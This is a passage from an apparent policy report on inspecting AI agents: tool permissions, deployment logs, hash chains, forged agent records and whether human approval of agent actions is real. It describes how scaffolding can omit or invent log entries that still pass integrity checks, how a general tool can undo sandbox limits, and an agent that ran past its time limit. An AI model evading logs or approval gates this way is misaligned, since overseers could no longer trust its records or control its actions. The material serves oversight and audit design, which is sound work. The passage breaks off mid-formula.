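| Invented examples | Tools that the researchers had added | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The scanner's best result, on InjecAgent, is the least informative because the needed tool always came first in the lists. A rule that flagged every tool after the first scored a perfect 1.000 without using the tools' names. The SWE-agent labels are also doubtful, because a tool that one run didn't use may be essential in the next. One MCP server with 622 tools had a large effect on the MCP scores. The gains on CrewAI and n8n held up in the team's checks, but the two AI models that produced those labels agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.52.

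A regulator shouldn't fine anyone based on the scanner's output alone, but these results don't rule out an automated check for a tool-only rule. Such a check only has to decide whether a tool takes actions, which is easier than deciding whether a task needs the tool. For example, a tool-only rule forbids "send email" even for an agent that needs it to answer customers. Yan tested an AI classifier on the easier question, using 100 tools that included deliberately ambiguous ones. The classifier matched the human labels for a tool's main action 90% of the time, but it got the full set of actions right for only 69% of the tools. That could be accurate enough to choose which tools an inspector reads first.

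CatchBench is less useful for an approval-gated rule because its configurations have no field for an approval gate. NIST's draft documentation templates also lack one. Zhao asked NIST to add a question about what determines whether a model's output action takes effect. An inspector could use the answer to learn where to look for the gate.

### Adding one general-purpose tool

Suppose the broker starts with an assistant whose only function is "search letters" and whose account can read one folder. It runs in a container with no internet access, starts when an employee asks a question, stops after ten steps and shows the answer on screen. The broker then considers either adding a function that runs code and giving the container internet access, or adding a browser. On Cihon and colleagues' scale, the three versions would score roughly as follows.

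| Attribute | Search only | Search and code execution | Search and a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Middle | High | Middle by the letter, high in effect |
| Environment | Low | Middle | Middle |
| Orchestration | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Human in the loop | High | High | High |
| Observability | Middle | Middle | Middle |

The search-only version complies with the tool-only rule. It scores high for autonomy on human in the loop because it asks nobody during a run, but it takes no action that would need approval. The scores for the other versions look only slightly worse, although the new tool can undo most of the original limits:

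- The assistant has no "send email" function, but code can contact a mail server, and a browser can open webmail.
- The search account can read only one folder, but code may find a broader password in its environment, and a browser may already be signed in to other services.
- The assistant stops after ten steps, but one step can run a program that sends a thousand messages.
- An employee starts every run, but code can create a scheduled job on any machine where it has the right to do so.

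Requiring an employee's approval before the new tool runs would be a weak remedy. An employee who approves "run this program" approves everything the program does, and may be unable to read its code.

The assistant's environment and credentials still limit what it can do. If the container has no network connection, holds no passwords and disappears after each session, code execution is effectively a powerful calculator, which the tool-only rule permits. A browser can't be sealed off like this because its purpose is to reach other computers. The broker could restrict it to a few websites and block it from signing in, but submitting a form on one of them would still be an action.

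Inspectors will often encounter such tools. *How are AI agents used?* reports UK AI Security Institute data on published agent tools, in which general-purpose tools made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since a developer may download a tool and never call it.

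### What code review misses

The scaffolding's code may not contain the list of tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them request a list of tools from a server while they are running. The server may belong to another company, and the reviewed code may contain only its address. Yan points out that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description match what it does. Publishers can attach hints about a tool's effects, but these are also the publisher's own claims. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes software that traces agents, tools, memory and MCP connections through source code in five frameworks. Such software can find a connection to an outside server, but it can't identify tools that the server adds after the analysis.

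A tool can also change after the inspector has approved it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current MCP programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a remedy in which publishers sign each definition, give it a fixed version number and must get new authorisation for any change in function. A law could require scaffolding to reject every tool that isn't on an approved, signed list. That check still wouldn't detect a server operator changing the code behind a tool without changing its definition. Read-only credentials would limit the damage, provided the server has no broader credentials of its own.

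Users and administrators can change settings without touching the code. Claude Code keeps default permissions in a settings file and has a mode that skips permission checks. An inspector can read from the code which settings exist, but not which ones the broker's staff chose. Judging a product by its most permissive setting would be the strictest approach, but it would fail many products that customers use safely. Otherwise, the inspector needs every user's settings and the history of changes. Claude Code's centrally managed policies could reduce this work if an employer can fix the rules for all its staff and the inspector can confirm that nobody can override them.

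The same problem affects platforms for building agents. Cihon and colleagues found that AutoGen Studio and Composio let users create applications with different degrees of autonomy. A platform's score shows only what customers could build with it, so each application needs its own inspection.

### Who should answer for scaffolding that a customer builds

Many companies buy access to a model through an API and write the scaffolding themselves. If the broker did this, even the provider's complete source code wouldn't show whether the broker's assistant sends email. The provider sees the requests that reach its servers, including any function descriptions from the broker, and the model's tool calls, but not the code that runs those calls, the passwords they use or the approval screen. A customer could also copy Aider's design and have its own program act on the model's ordinary text, and then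 the provider wouldn't see function descriptions either.

The strongest reason to hold the customer responsible is that it controls the system's permissions. The broker can revoke a password or restrict a function and show an inspector that it has done so, while the provider can do neither. Cihon and colleagues similarly observe that AutoGen's downstream developers have ultimate control over how they configure their applications.

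Regulators might still prefer to hold the model's provider responsible, because there are few large providers and potentially thousands of customers, many of them small firms without a security team. A provider can also cut off a customer that breaks the rule. But to police every customer, the provider would have to read their traffic, which in the broker's case includes letters about insurance claims. It would also be responsible for code it can't inspect, and a customer could avoid scrutiny by running a model with public weights on its own machines.

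A workable law could hold whoever controls each setting responsible for it. The organisation that gives a system its credentials and decides when it must ask a person for approval would be responsible for unapproved actions. If a software firm built the assistant for the broker, the firm would be responsible if the approval gate didn't work, and the broker would be responsible if it switched off a working gate. The model's provider would be responsible for any scaffolding it supplies, for the accuracy of its documentation, and for continuing to serve a customer after learning of a breach.

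The makers of frameworks and ready-made scaffolding should also be partly responsible for their default settings, because customers tend to keep them. In Cihon and colleagues' sample, most developers used AutoGen's defaults, although Composio repeatedly overrode the default that kept code inside a container. A safe default would protect customers who never check the settings, and changing it would leave a line of code that an inspector can find.

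Inspectors would still need to know which customers to visit. A law could require API customers to declare whether their system takes actions, which functions it can call and who is responsible for its permissions. The provider would keep these declarations without having to verify them. If the broker declared a search-only assistant but its API requests listed a "send email" function, an inspector would have a reason to ask for the scaffolding.

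## Reading deployment logs

After reading the code and permissions of the insurance broker's assistant, an inspector still needs the deployment log to find out which emails the assistant sent. The scaffolding usually writes that log, so the inspector also needs an independent record to check it against.

### What a useful entry contains

Suppose the assistant emails a claim form to an outside lawyer. An invented entry for that action might hold these details.

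| Field | Example | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffolding versions | Model 4.2, scaffolding build 118 | Whether the inspected version took the action |
| Tool and its version | "Send email", version 3.1 | Whether the tool had changed since its approval |
| Action with its arguments | Recipient's address, hash of the attachment | What the action did, and to whom |
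| Permission used | Grant 207 | Whether an approval covered this recipient and attachment |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Whether the approval came first |
| Shared identifier | The message number that the mail gateway also stores | Which entry in another log describes the same email |

Designers easily forget the shared identifier. Without it, the inspector has to match entries across logs by time, and can't tell apart two emails the assistant sent in the same second.

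Existing logs cover much of this table. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that they typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It describes these records as insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If a rule requires approval before an action, the permission is the missing field that an inspector would need most.

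### The AI Act and two draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields the logs must contain.

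The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, explains that these logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A legislature could adapt the last requirement for a rule on systems that need human approval to act, so that the log names the person who approved each email or payment.

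According to the EU AI Act's *Article 12* page, the duty takes effect with the other postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. It probably wouldn't cover the broker's assistant. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. That minimum is short for an investigation. If a national authority waits the full four months for the AI Office to decide whether to investigate a provider, logs that were two months old at the start may have been deleted.

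Two draft standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, add detail. The first is an international standard on AI logging, and the second is a European standard that refers to it and is meant to help companies comply with Article 12. The international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes entries that can include a time, a source, an event type, a severity level and the content itself. According to VDE's summary, this draft requires information that includes error codes, retries, escalation steps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These details help diagnose malfunctions, but an assistant that sends an unapproved email may produce no error.

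The 2025 draft also requires organisations to select events for logging according to risk. A provider that considers outgoing emails low-risk could therefore leave them out. The provider would have to explain its criteria in the technical documentation, so an inspector should read the documentation before the log. The documentation must also cover how the system handles failures that could lose log entries, such as a full log memory.

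The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes closer to what an inspector needs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. It also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, which could cover a missing approval. If a hazard can cause irreversible harm, companies must keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

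*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described both standards in June, when they were still drafts. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) have temporarily allowed AI standards to skip a formal vote if this consultation goes well, and any comments are held over for the next version. An undated list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows prEN 18229-1 as still in development.

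CEN plans to publish the two standards in May and June 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then review harmonised standards before it cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Until a standard is cited, authorities will not presume that a company following it meets the legal requirement it covers. If CEN keeps to its dates, the Commission will have about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

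The international draft allows logging components inside or outside the AI system, but only an outside component could give an inspector an independent record.

### How a hash chain works

Many logging systems use a hash chain to protect their entries. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The logging software builds the chain in three steps:

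1. It hashes the first entry, e₁, and stores the result, h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the second entry and hashes them together, which gives h₂.
3. It repeats this for each new entry, so that hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function.

To verify the log, an inspector recalculates every hash and compares the results with the stored ones. A toy version shows what this can detect. Each entry is a number, and each hash is the last three digits of the sum of the entry and 31 times the previous hash, starting from a hash of zero. Anyone could forge a hash this simple, but the chain works in the same way. The entry 412 stands for the assistant reading a letter, 87 for sending an unapproved email, and 530 for saving a draft.

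| What happened to the log | Hash after 412 | Hash after 87 | Hash after 530 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding logged all three | 412 | 859 | 159 |
| Somebody later changed 87 to 88 | 412 | 860 | 190 |
| The scaffolding never logged 87 | 412 | No entry | 302 |

If somebody edits the second entry, the inspector calculates a final hash of 190 but finds 159 in the log. The editor could also replace the stored hashes, so an outsider should receive a copy of each new hash as soon as the software creates it. Once the outsider has 159, the inspector can detect any later edit or deletion by comparing the recalculated hash with that copy.

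The omission is different because it happened before the software calculated a hash. For a log that contains only entries 412 and 530, 302 is the correct result, and the outsider would have received the same number, so the check passes. A false entry also passes if the scaffolding writes it before the software calculates the hash. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since the scaffolding would give the next number to whichever entry it wrote next.

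### How well readers detect a false record

People or AI models might still notice that a record is implausible. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the scaffolding of five open-source coding agents (opencode, Cline, Aider, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent). Each agent worked on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents with synthetic data, and others used material from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems. The 140 main runs used Claude Sonnet 5.

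Three AI models then examined the records: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also received the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code, neither of which the scaffolding had written. They had to describe the agent's steps, identify the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. They cited passages to support their answers, and a mechanical rule labelled each passage by who had written it.

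The one-writer figures below come from the paper's September version, and the abstract of the November version repeats the main findings. The record was useful for diagnosis, since Claude named the fault in 91% of runs when it had the record and in 64% when it had only the two outside items. But only 16% to 22% of the examiners' citations on the first two questions were to something the scaffolding hadn't written, and all of those were to the two outside items.

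The examiners also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Claude labelled 87% of its citations as corroborated, but 69% qualified under the labelling rule, which also accepts tool output that the scaffolding recorded. The gap was 46 percentage points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. An inspector who uses an AI model to summarise logs shouldn't rely on the model's own account of how well it has checked them.

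To test the third question, the researchers deleted, rewrote or invented a passage in each of 115 records.

| Reader | Altered records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 50% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | About 40% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The team revised its method for making these forgeries until Claude, shown both copies, could no longer pick out the edited one significantly more often than by chance. Less careful edits might be easier to find, but a company with something to hide has good reason to edit carefully.

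Even records that nobody had tampered with could be wrong. In one run, the scaffolding recorded a normal finish although its seven-minute limit had failed to stop the agent. In another, the record contained a message that the model had never produced. Neither error was visible from the record alone. The first error matters for a tool-only rule because an inspector checking for unattended loops would look for that time limit.

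Dai and colleagues also surveyed sixteen agent frameworks, the thirteen from Rombaut's study and three others. They looked for a record that an outsider could check against something the scaffolding hadn't written and, according to the November version, found none. Three of the frameworks had an audit log that preserved past entries, but a reader would have to trust the software that wrote it.

AI models did most of this survey by reading source code and citing files and line numbers. A second company's model also found no framework with tamper-evident records. Two people rechecked 33 verdicts and agreed with 26, but none of the 33 were about tamper-evident records. Since the code is public, a framework's developers could easily point out a mistake. The survey didn't cover commercial products without public code, such as Claude Code.

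### What a second writer adds

In the other half of the experiment, the sandbox around the agents separately logged what passed between the scaffolding and the model. The researchers compared this log with the record to find exchanges that were missing from the record and entries that were made up.

In 28 further runs, Aider's scaffolding was made to write false records from the start. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it recorded a test run that never happened. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, but comparing them with the ledger showed that they were false.

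The results on edited copies differ greatly between the two versions of the paper:

- In September, the two checks together reported 98 of 115 alterations. But the check for inventions also flagged 52 of 95 clean copies, and the check for omissions flagged 19 of 115. With so many false alarms, an inspector couldn't use a mismatch as proof.
- In November, the method reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records, in runs driven by another company's model. On a separate set of records in five formats, it reported 109 of 115.

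The November test is also better designed, because the researchers fixed every rule before the 66 altered and 84 clean records existed. In September, they had based the rules for inventions partly on records that they also used in the test. The November test produced no false alarms among the 84 clean records, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would matter if a regulator used the method on thousands of companies.

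The ledger has other limits. The sandbox can show that a program ran but not what it returned, and in September it caught none of four rewritten tool outputs. The researchers also did not test scaffolding that writes messages in the user's name. This gap would be serious under an approval-gated rule, since a dishonest developer could forge a user message such as "yes, send it". The researchers assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest, and no scaffolding in the study tried to bypass it. A regulator would therefore want the ledger run outside the inspected company, with a network that blocks any other route to the model.

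### Where an independent record can come from

Inspectors won't usually find such a ledger, but other organisations often keep records of the same actions for their own purposes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three measures that recur in later proposals: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier shows whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, if so, which one. Unlike a watermark in a text or image, it also covers an agent's use of outside tools and services.

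When people and the assistant share an email account, an identifier would help show which emails the assistant sent. If the broker's sign-in system gave the assistant its own account, the mail gateway's log would show this. The identifier should come from the sign-in system because the scaffolding could leave it out.

The table below applies this idea to records that already exist. The law varies between countries, so the entries are a general assessment.

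| Record | Who holds it | Whether a regulator can obtain it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| API log of inputs, offered functions and tool calls | The model's provider | Easier if the provider is under inspection; a customer's traffic may need a separate legal power | High, because it includes customers' letters |
| Cloud and network logs of connections, times and data volumes | The cloud host or the broker's network team | From the broker during an inspection, or from the host if the law allows demands to third parties | Lower, if the logs exclude content |
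| Email gateway log of senders, recipients, times and attachment hashes | The broker or an outside mail company | From the broker; a mail company may require a court order, above all for message content | Moderate without content, high with it |
| Payment records | The bank | With the account holder's consent or under a specific legal power | High, because they include unrelated payments |
| The message or payment as it arrived | Customers, lawyers and other recipients | By asking them; compulsion is harder | The recipient learns about the inspection, and the message may concern other people |

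A model provider's API log is the closest equivalent to the ledger in *Hearsay*. It can show that the model output a request to send an email, but not that the broker's scaffolding sent it. The log may also have been deleted or never kept. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research, lists APIs that don't record inputs or outputs, and options to delete logs after a certain period, among the ways to protect users' privacy. A broker that handles medical claims might reasonably insist on both.

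A law could require the provider to keep less, such as the function's name, the time and a hash of the arguments for each tool call. If the broker later produced an email, the inspector could hash its details the same way and check for a match. Somebody could guess a short argument, such as an email address, by hashing many candidates, so the provider would need to mix a secret key into the hash. The record wouldn't be independent if the provider were itself under inspection, and a broker that runs public weights on its own machines has no provider's log.

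Network logs are most useful for checking a tool-only rule. If the container that runs the assistant made no outgoing connections in March, it can't have sent an email over the network. But the assistant may need some connections, such as one to the model, and encryption usually hides their contents. The broker's administrator may also be able to turn this logging off.

A payment missing from a bank's records leaves a visible discrepancy, because the opening balance, plus money received and minus money paid, must equal the closing balance. Email records have no such check, so the inspector could instead ask a few dozen recipients for copies of what they received. This takes little effort and is hard for the broker to manipulate, but it works only for recipients whom the inspector can identify from another record.

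Collecting all of this in one place is risky, because a regulator that routinely stored every AI-related email and payment could monitor much of the economy. Chan and colleagues discuss how their measures affect privacy and the concentration of power. For most checks, the regulator could start with times, recipients and hashes, and ask for content only when two records disagree.

### How many entries to read

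An inspector who can't read every entry can draw a random sample. As with random tests of a model, the chance that n entries all miss the breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of logged actions that breach the rule. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that number can be no higher than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of logged actions in breach | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
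|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the inspector needs about 3/p entries. The log's length hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample. This estimate also assumes the inspector recognises every breach in the sample.

A clean sample doesn't show that no breach occurred. After 299 clean entries, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the log's entries are breaches, but if the broker's assistant sent 40,000 emails in March, that could still mean almost 400 breaches. If only one of the 40,000 emails was unapproved, the inspector would have to read 38,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Software should therefore check every delivery against the grants, and people should sample only what needs judgement, such as whether a message went beyond what its approver agreed to.

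Sampling more log entries cannot reveal actions that the scaffolding never logged. Suppose the assistant sent 10,000 emails, 100 of them without approval, and its scaffolding logged only the 9,900 approved ones. The log contains no breaches, so the chance of missing them is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for every sample size n, even if the inspector reads all 9,900 entries.

The inspector can fix this by sampling from the mail gateway's record instead. It lists all 10,000 deliveries, of which 1% are in breach, so a random sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one delivery without a grant. This works only for emails that pass through the gateway. If the assistant sent a message through a website's contact form, the inspector would need to check the network log or ask the recipient.

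The inspector should first obtain the latest hash of the broker's log, then choose entries at random, and then request them. If the broker knew the selection before providing the hash, it could alter those entries and rebuild the chain. The inspector should also sample from the whole month instead of reading one full day, because an approval gate that failed for a single afternoon would not show up in the entries for any other day.

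## Checking that a person really approves

An inspector can't tell from even a complete log of email approvals whether the approver read any of the emails. The insurance broker's assistant may correctly hold each message until somebody clicks, while an employee clicks thousands of times a day without looking. An inspector enforcing an approval-gated rule therefore has to examine the person's work as well as the software. Courts and regulators have already had to do this under laws that require human involvement in some automated decisions.

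### Laws that already require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, according to the text on activeMind.legal. These duties concern what a person can do, so a working stop button that nobody ever presses could satisfy them. An inspector would therefore mainly check the interface and the people assigned to it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that oversight depends on those people having enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice that something is wrong.

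The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector would have to find two confirmations by different people, both made before the deployer acted. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The inspector should also ask whether the second person could see the first one's answer, since a colleague who sees "match confirmed" may just agree. Article 14 exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats double verification as disproportionate. These fields probably use such systems most.

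Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) reads it as a prohibition. It has exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Most disputes are about the word "solely". Under EU guidelines from 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise companies to record how far people were involved, and at what stage.

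The newest law is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer that wants to avoid the duty may claim that the software played only a small part.

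| Law | What an inspector would have to establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People could understand, override and stop the system | The interface, training records, a live test of the stop function |
| AI Act, biometric rule | Two qualified people separately confirmed the match before anyone acted on it | Two timed entries under different accounts, and what each person saw |
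| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority had a real influence on the decision | Case files, contacts with the person affected, reversed decisions |
| California SB 947 | A person corroborated the output with evidence | The evidence consulted, the reviewer's reasons, outputs that the reviewer rejected |

SB 947 also creates a record outside the employer's files. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the employer must give the dismissed employee a written notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. An inspector could collect these notices from employees and ask for the evidence behind each one. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law. ITPro's *California bans firing by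 ‘robo boss’* (2026) adds that legislators removed protections for gig workers, so the drivers and couriers in the two best-documented European cases would fall outside the law if they worked as independent contractors.

### The Uber rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers in three linked cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and Uber told the court that its risk team then investigated each case by hand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that internal protocols required staff to look beyond the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the first trial, two employees had to agree before a deactivation.

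The lower court had accepted that people were involved. The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers and said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Turner (2023), a barrister on the drivers' side. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

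The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an in-person interview before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that, and the court considered it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. An interview can also be a formality, but the driver knows whether it took place, so the evidence doesn't depend on the company alone.

Uber's protocols and two-person rule did not replace case records. The AI Act's biometric rule could have the same weakness if the second person routinely clicks after the first. An auditor who uses the three verdicts on auditable claims might have called the claim about the three drivers undecidable, but the court held Uber's failure to explain the human role against it. This removes the advantage a company could gain from keeping poor records. A legislature could write that burden of proof into an approval-gated rule.

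Uber also argued that details of its fraud checks were trade secrets, but the court ruled that this didn't justify withholding all information. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber still hadn't complied with the order to explain its decisions about two drivers. By then it owed €584,000 in penalties at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

### The Foodinho inspection

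Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could go further than the Dutch judges because its inspectors had access to the databases of Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy. The authority opened its investigation after press reports that Foodinho had deactivated the account of a rider who died in a road accident during a delivery. Inspectors visited several times between December 2022 and July 2023 and had staff search the platform in front of them. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what they found.

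Foodinho admitted that its system automatically blocked accounts, for instance when a rider's document had expired. It maintained that people decided on deactivations, which are usually permanent, and submitted an expert report to prove this. The authority rejected each piece of evidence.

| Foodinho's evidence | The authority's objection |
|---|---|
| A statement that staff manually checked the data | Nothing showed that the check had a meaningful influence on the decision |
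| An average rate of checking new riders' documents that a person could manage | The average hid peaks well above the rate that the experts themselves considered humanly possible |
| 3,768 deactivations from 1 March to 20 December 2022, a modest workload | Inspection records had 6,369 for the whole of 2022, almost 40% more per day, plus 53,861 blocks |
| A database search for manual deactivations | The search selected only records with an operator's email address, so it left out any that the system had made itself |

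The search is the most serious flaw, because a list that contains only human decisions will always make it look as if humans made every decision, however many the software made. An inspector should therefore write the database query, or at least read it, and start with all the actions before looking for those with an approver.

The workload figures are weaker evidence. The deactivations and blocks add up to 60,230 a year, or about 165 a day, so five people working eight-hour days could spend more than 14 minutes on each. The authority concluded only that the experts had not proved human involvement, not that review was impossible. The experts had inferred that involvement from a low workload, and the real workload was higher.

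For some deactivations, a reviewer had almost nothing to decide. One ground was that a rider had booked two or more shifts in under a second, which the company took as proof that the rider was using a bot. An inspector can test for this by asking what finding would change the reviewer's decision. A court in Palermo had raised a related objection to Foodinho's systems in 2023. It held that the company hadn't proved any human involvement, and that any such involvement would come when someone entered data or started the system, not at the final decision.

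The database also contradicted Foodinho's account of who its reviewers were. The company had said that outside call centres only helped register riders and support them during deliveries, but their operators had deactivated accounts as well. Foodinho couldn't show that it had instructed them on this beforehand. Operators had also entered "reassignments" (orders that a rider declined or handed back) as a reason, although the company claimed not to use that reason in Italy.

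Italy's privacy authority found that Foodinho had breached Article 22 by failing to provide safeguards such as human intervention, as it had also found in 2021. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that the new fine was €5 million. That total also covered other violations, so it doesn't show how much of the fine was for missing human review.

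### How people use approval prompts

Neither case involved an AI agent that asks before it acts, but in 2026 Anthropic published figures on one that does, its coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. A separate post, *Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see.

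Full automatic approval would break an approval-gated rule whenever the agent took an action on the rule's list, because no person decides. The log must therefore distinguish a person's click from an automatic approval. Experienced users do keep some control, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programming tool, but under an approval-gated rule an interruption can come too late, because the agent may already have sent the email.

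These figures come from the product's maker and cover people who mostly write software on their own projects. A programmer can often undo a bad edit in seconds, but an insurance clerk can't recall a letter already emailed to a customer. The clerk may be more careful for that reason, or less careful because the letters are someone else's.

### What a high acceptance rate proves

Excellent review and worthless review can both produce a 93% acceptance rate. Suppose an AI assistant proposes 1,000 emails, 70 of which break the company's policy. One employee reads them all and refuses exactly those 70. Another refuses 70 at random and stops about five of the bad ones. Both accept 93% of the emails. A higher rate doesn't prove that review is careless, because if only one email in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%.

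The general formula has three unknowns. If v is the share of proposed actions that deserve refusal, c the share of those that the approver stops, and f the share of acceptable actions that the approver refuses by mistake, then

acceptance rate = 1 − [vc + (1 − v)f]

An inspector can't calculate the catch rate, c, from the acceptance rate alone. But the approver can't have stopped more bad actions than the total number they refused. If a later check of the 1,000 emails finds that 100 should have been refused, an approver who refused 70 let at least 30 of those through.

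Approvers will probably miss some of an AI system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a warning aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

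Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. The radiologists had to give their own ratings, while someone at an approval prompt only has to click, so the broker's staff may well do worse. But an email to the wrong recipient is easier to recognise than an ambiguous scan.

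### What an inspector can measure

The simplest measure is the time available for each approval. A person who approves 4,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has an average of 7.2 seconds for each, even with no breaks. At about four words a second, that is enough time to read 29 words. If the actions are customer letters with attachments, the approver can't have read them all.

The average alone can mislead, as it did in Foodinho's expert report. An approver would also average 7.2 seconds by spending two seconds on each of 3,600 routine reminders and 54 seconds on each of 400 unusual letters, which might be reasonable. The inspector needs the time of every display and every click, sorted by approver and type of action. Very short times can rule out a proper review, but long ones don't prove that it took place, because an employee may leave the window open while doing something else.

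The refusal rate is more informative when the inspector compares approvers who receive similar work. If four people refuse between 2% and 4% of emails and a fifth has refused none in six months, the fifth needs a closer look. Edits also count, because an employee who corrects an attachment before approving the email has influenced the outcome. The Amsterdam court found no trace of such influence. The inspector can ask for the last twenty emails that someone refused or changed, with reasons, and ask the customers concerned what they received. A target for refusals would backfire, since staff could meet it by refusing harmless emails.

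The inspector must also find out what the approver saw on the screen. The log may tie an approval to the exact recipient and attachment even though the approver saw only "Send reply to customer?" The inspector can replay a sample of requests in the same interface version and screen size, and look for recipients hidden behind "and 14 others", attachments that don't open and amounts below the visible part of the window. If the approver reads the model's summary instead of the action, the inspector should compare the summary with the action.

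### Planted test actions

The only direct way to measure the catch rate is to submit actions that the approver ought to refuse. Airports test screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. For the broker, an inspector might plant an email with another customer's medical report attached, or a payment with one digit of the account number changed. If the employee approves a planted action, software behind the gate has to discard it. The inspector should choose the violations, since the company would be tempted to choose obvious ones.

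Suppose the approvers stop 45 of 60 planted violations. The catch rate is 45/60 = 75%, but with only 60 tests the true rate could be rather different. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates the range from the observed rate p, the number of tests n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

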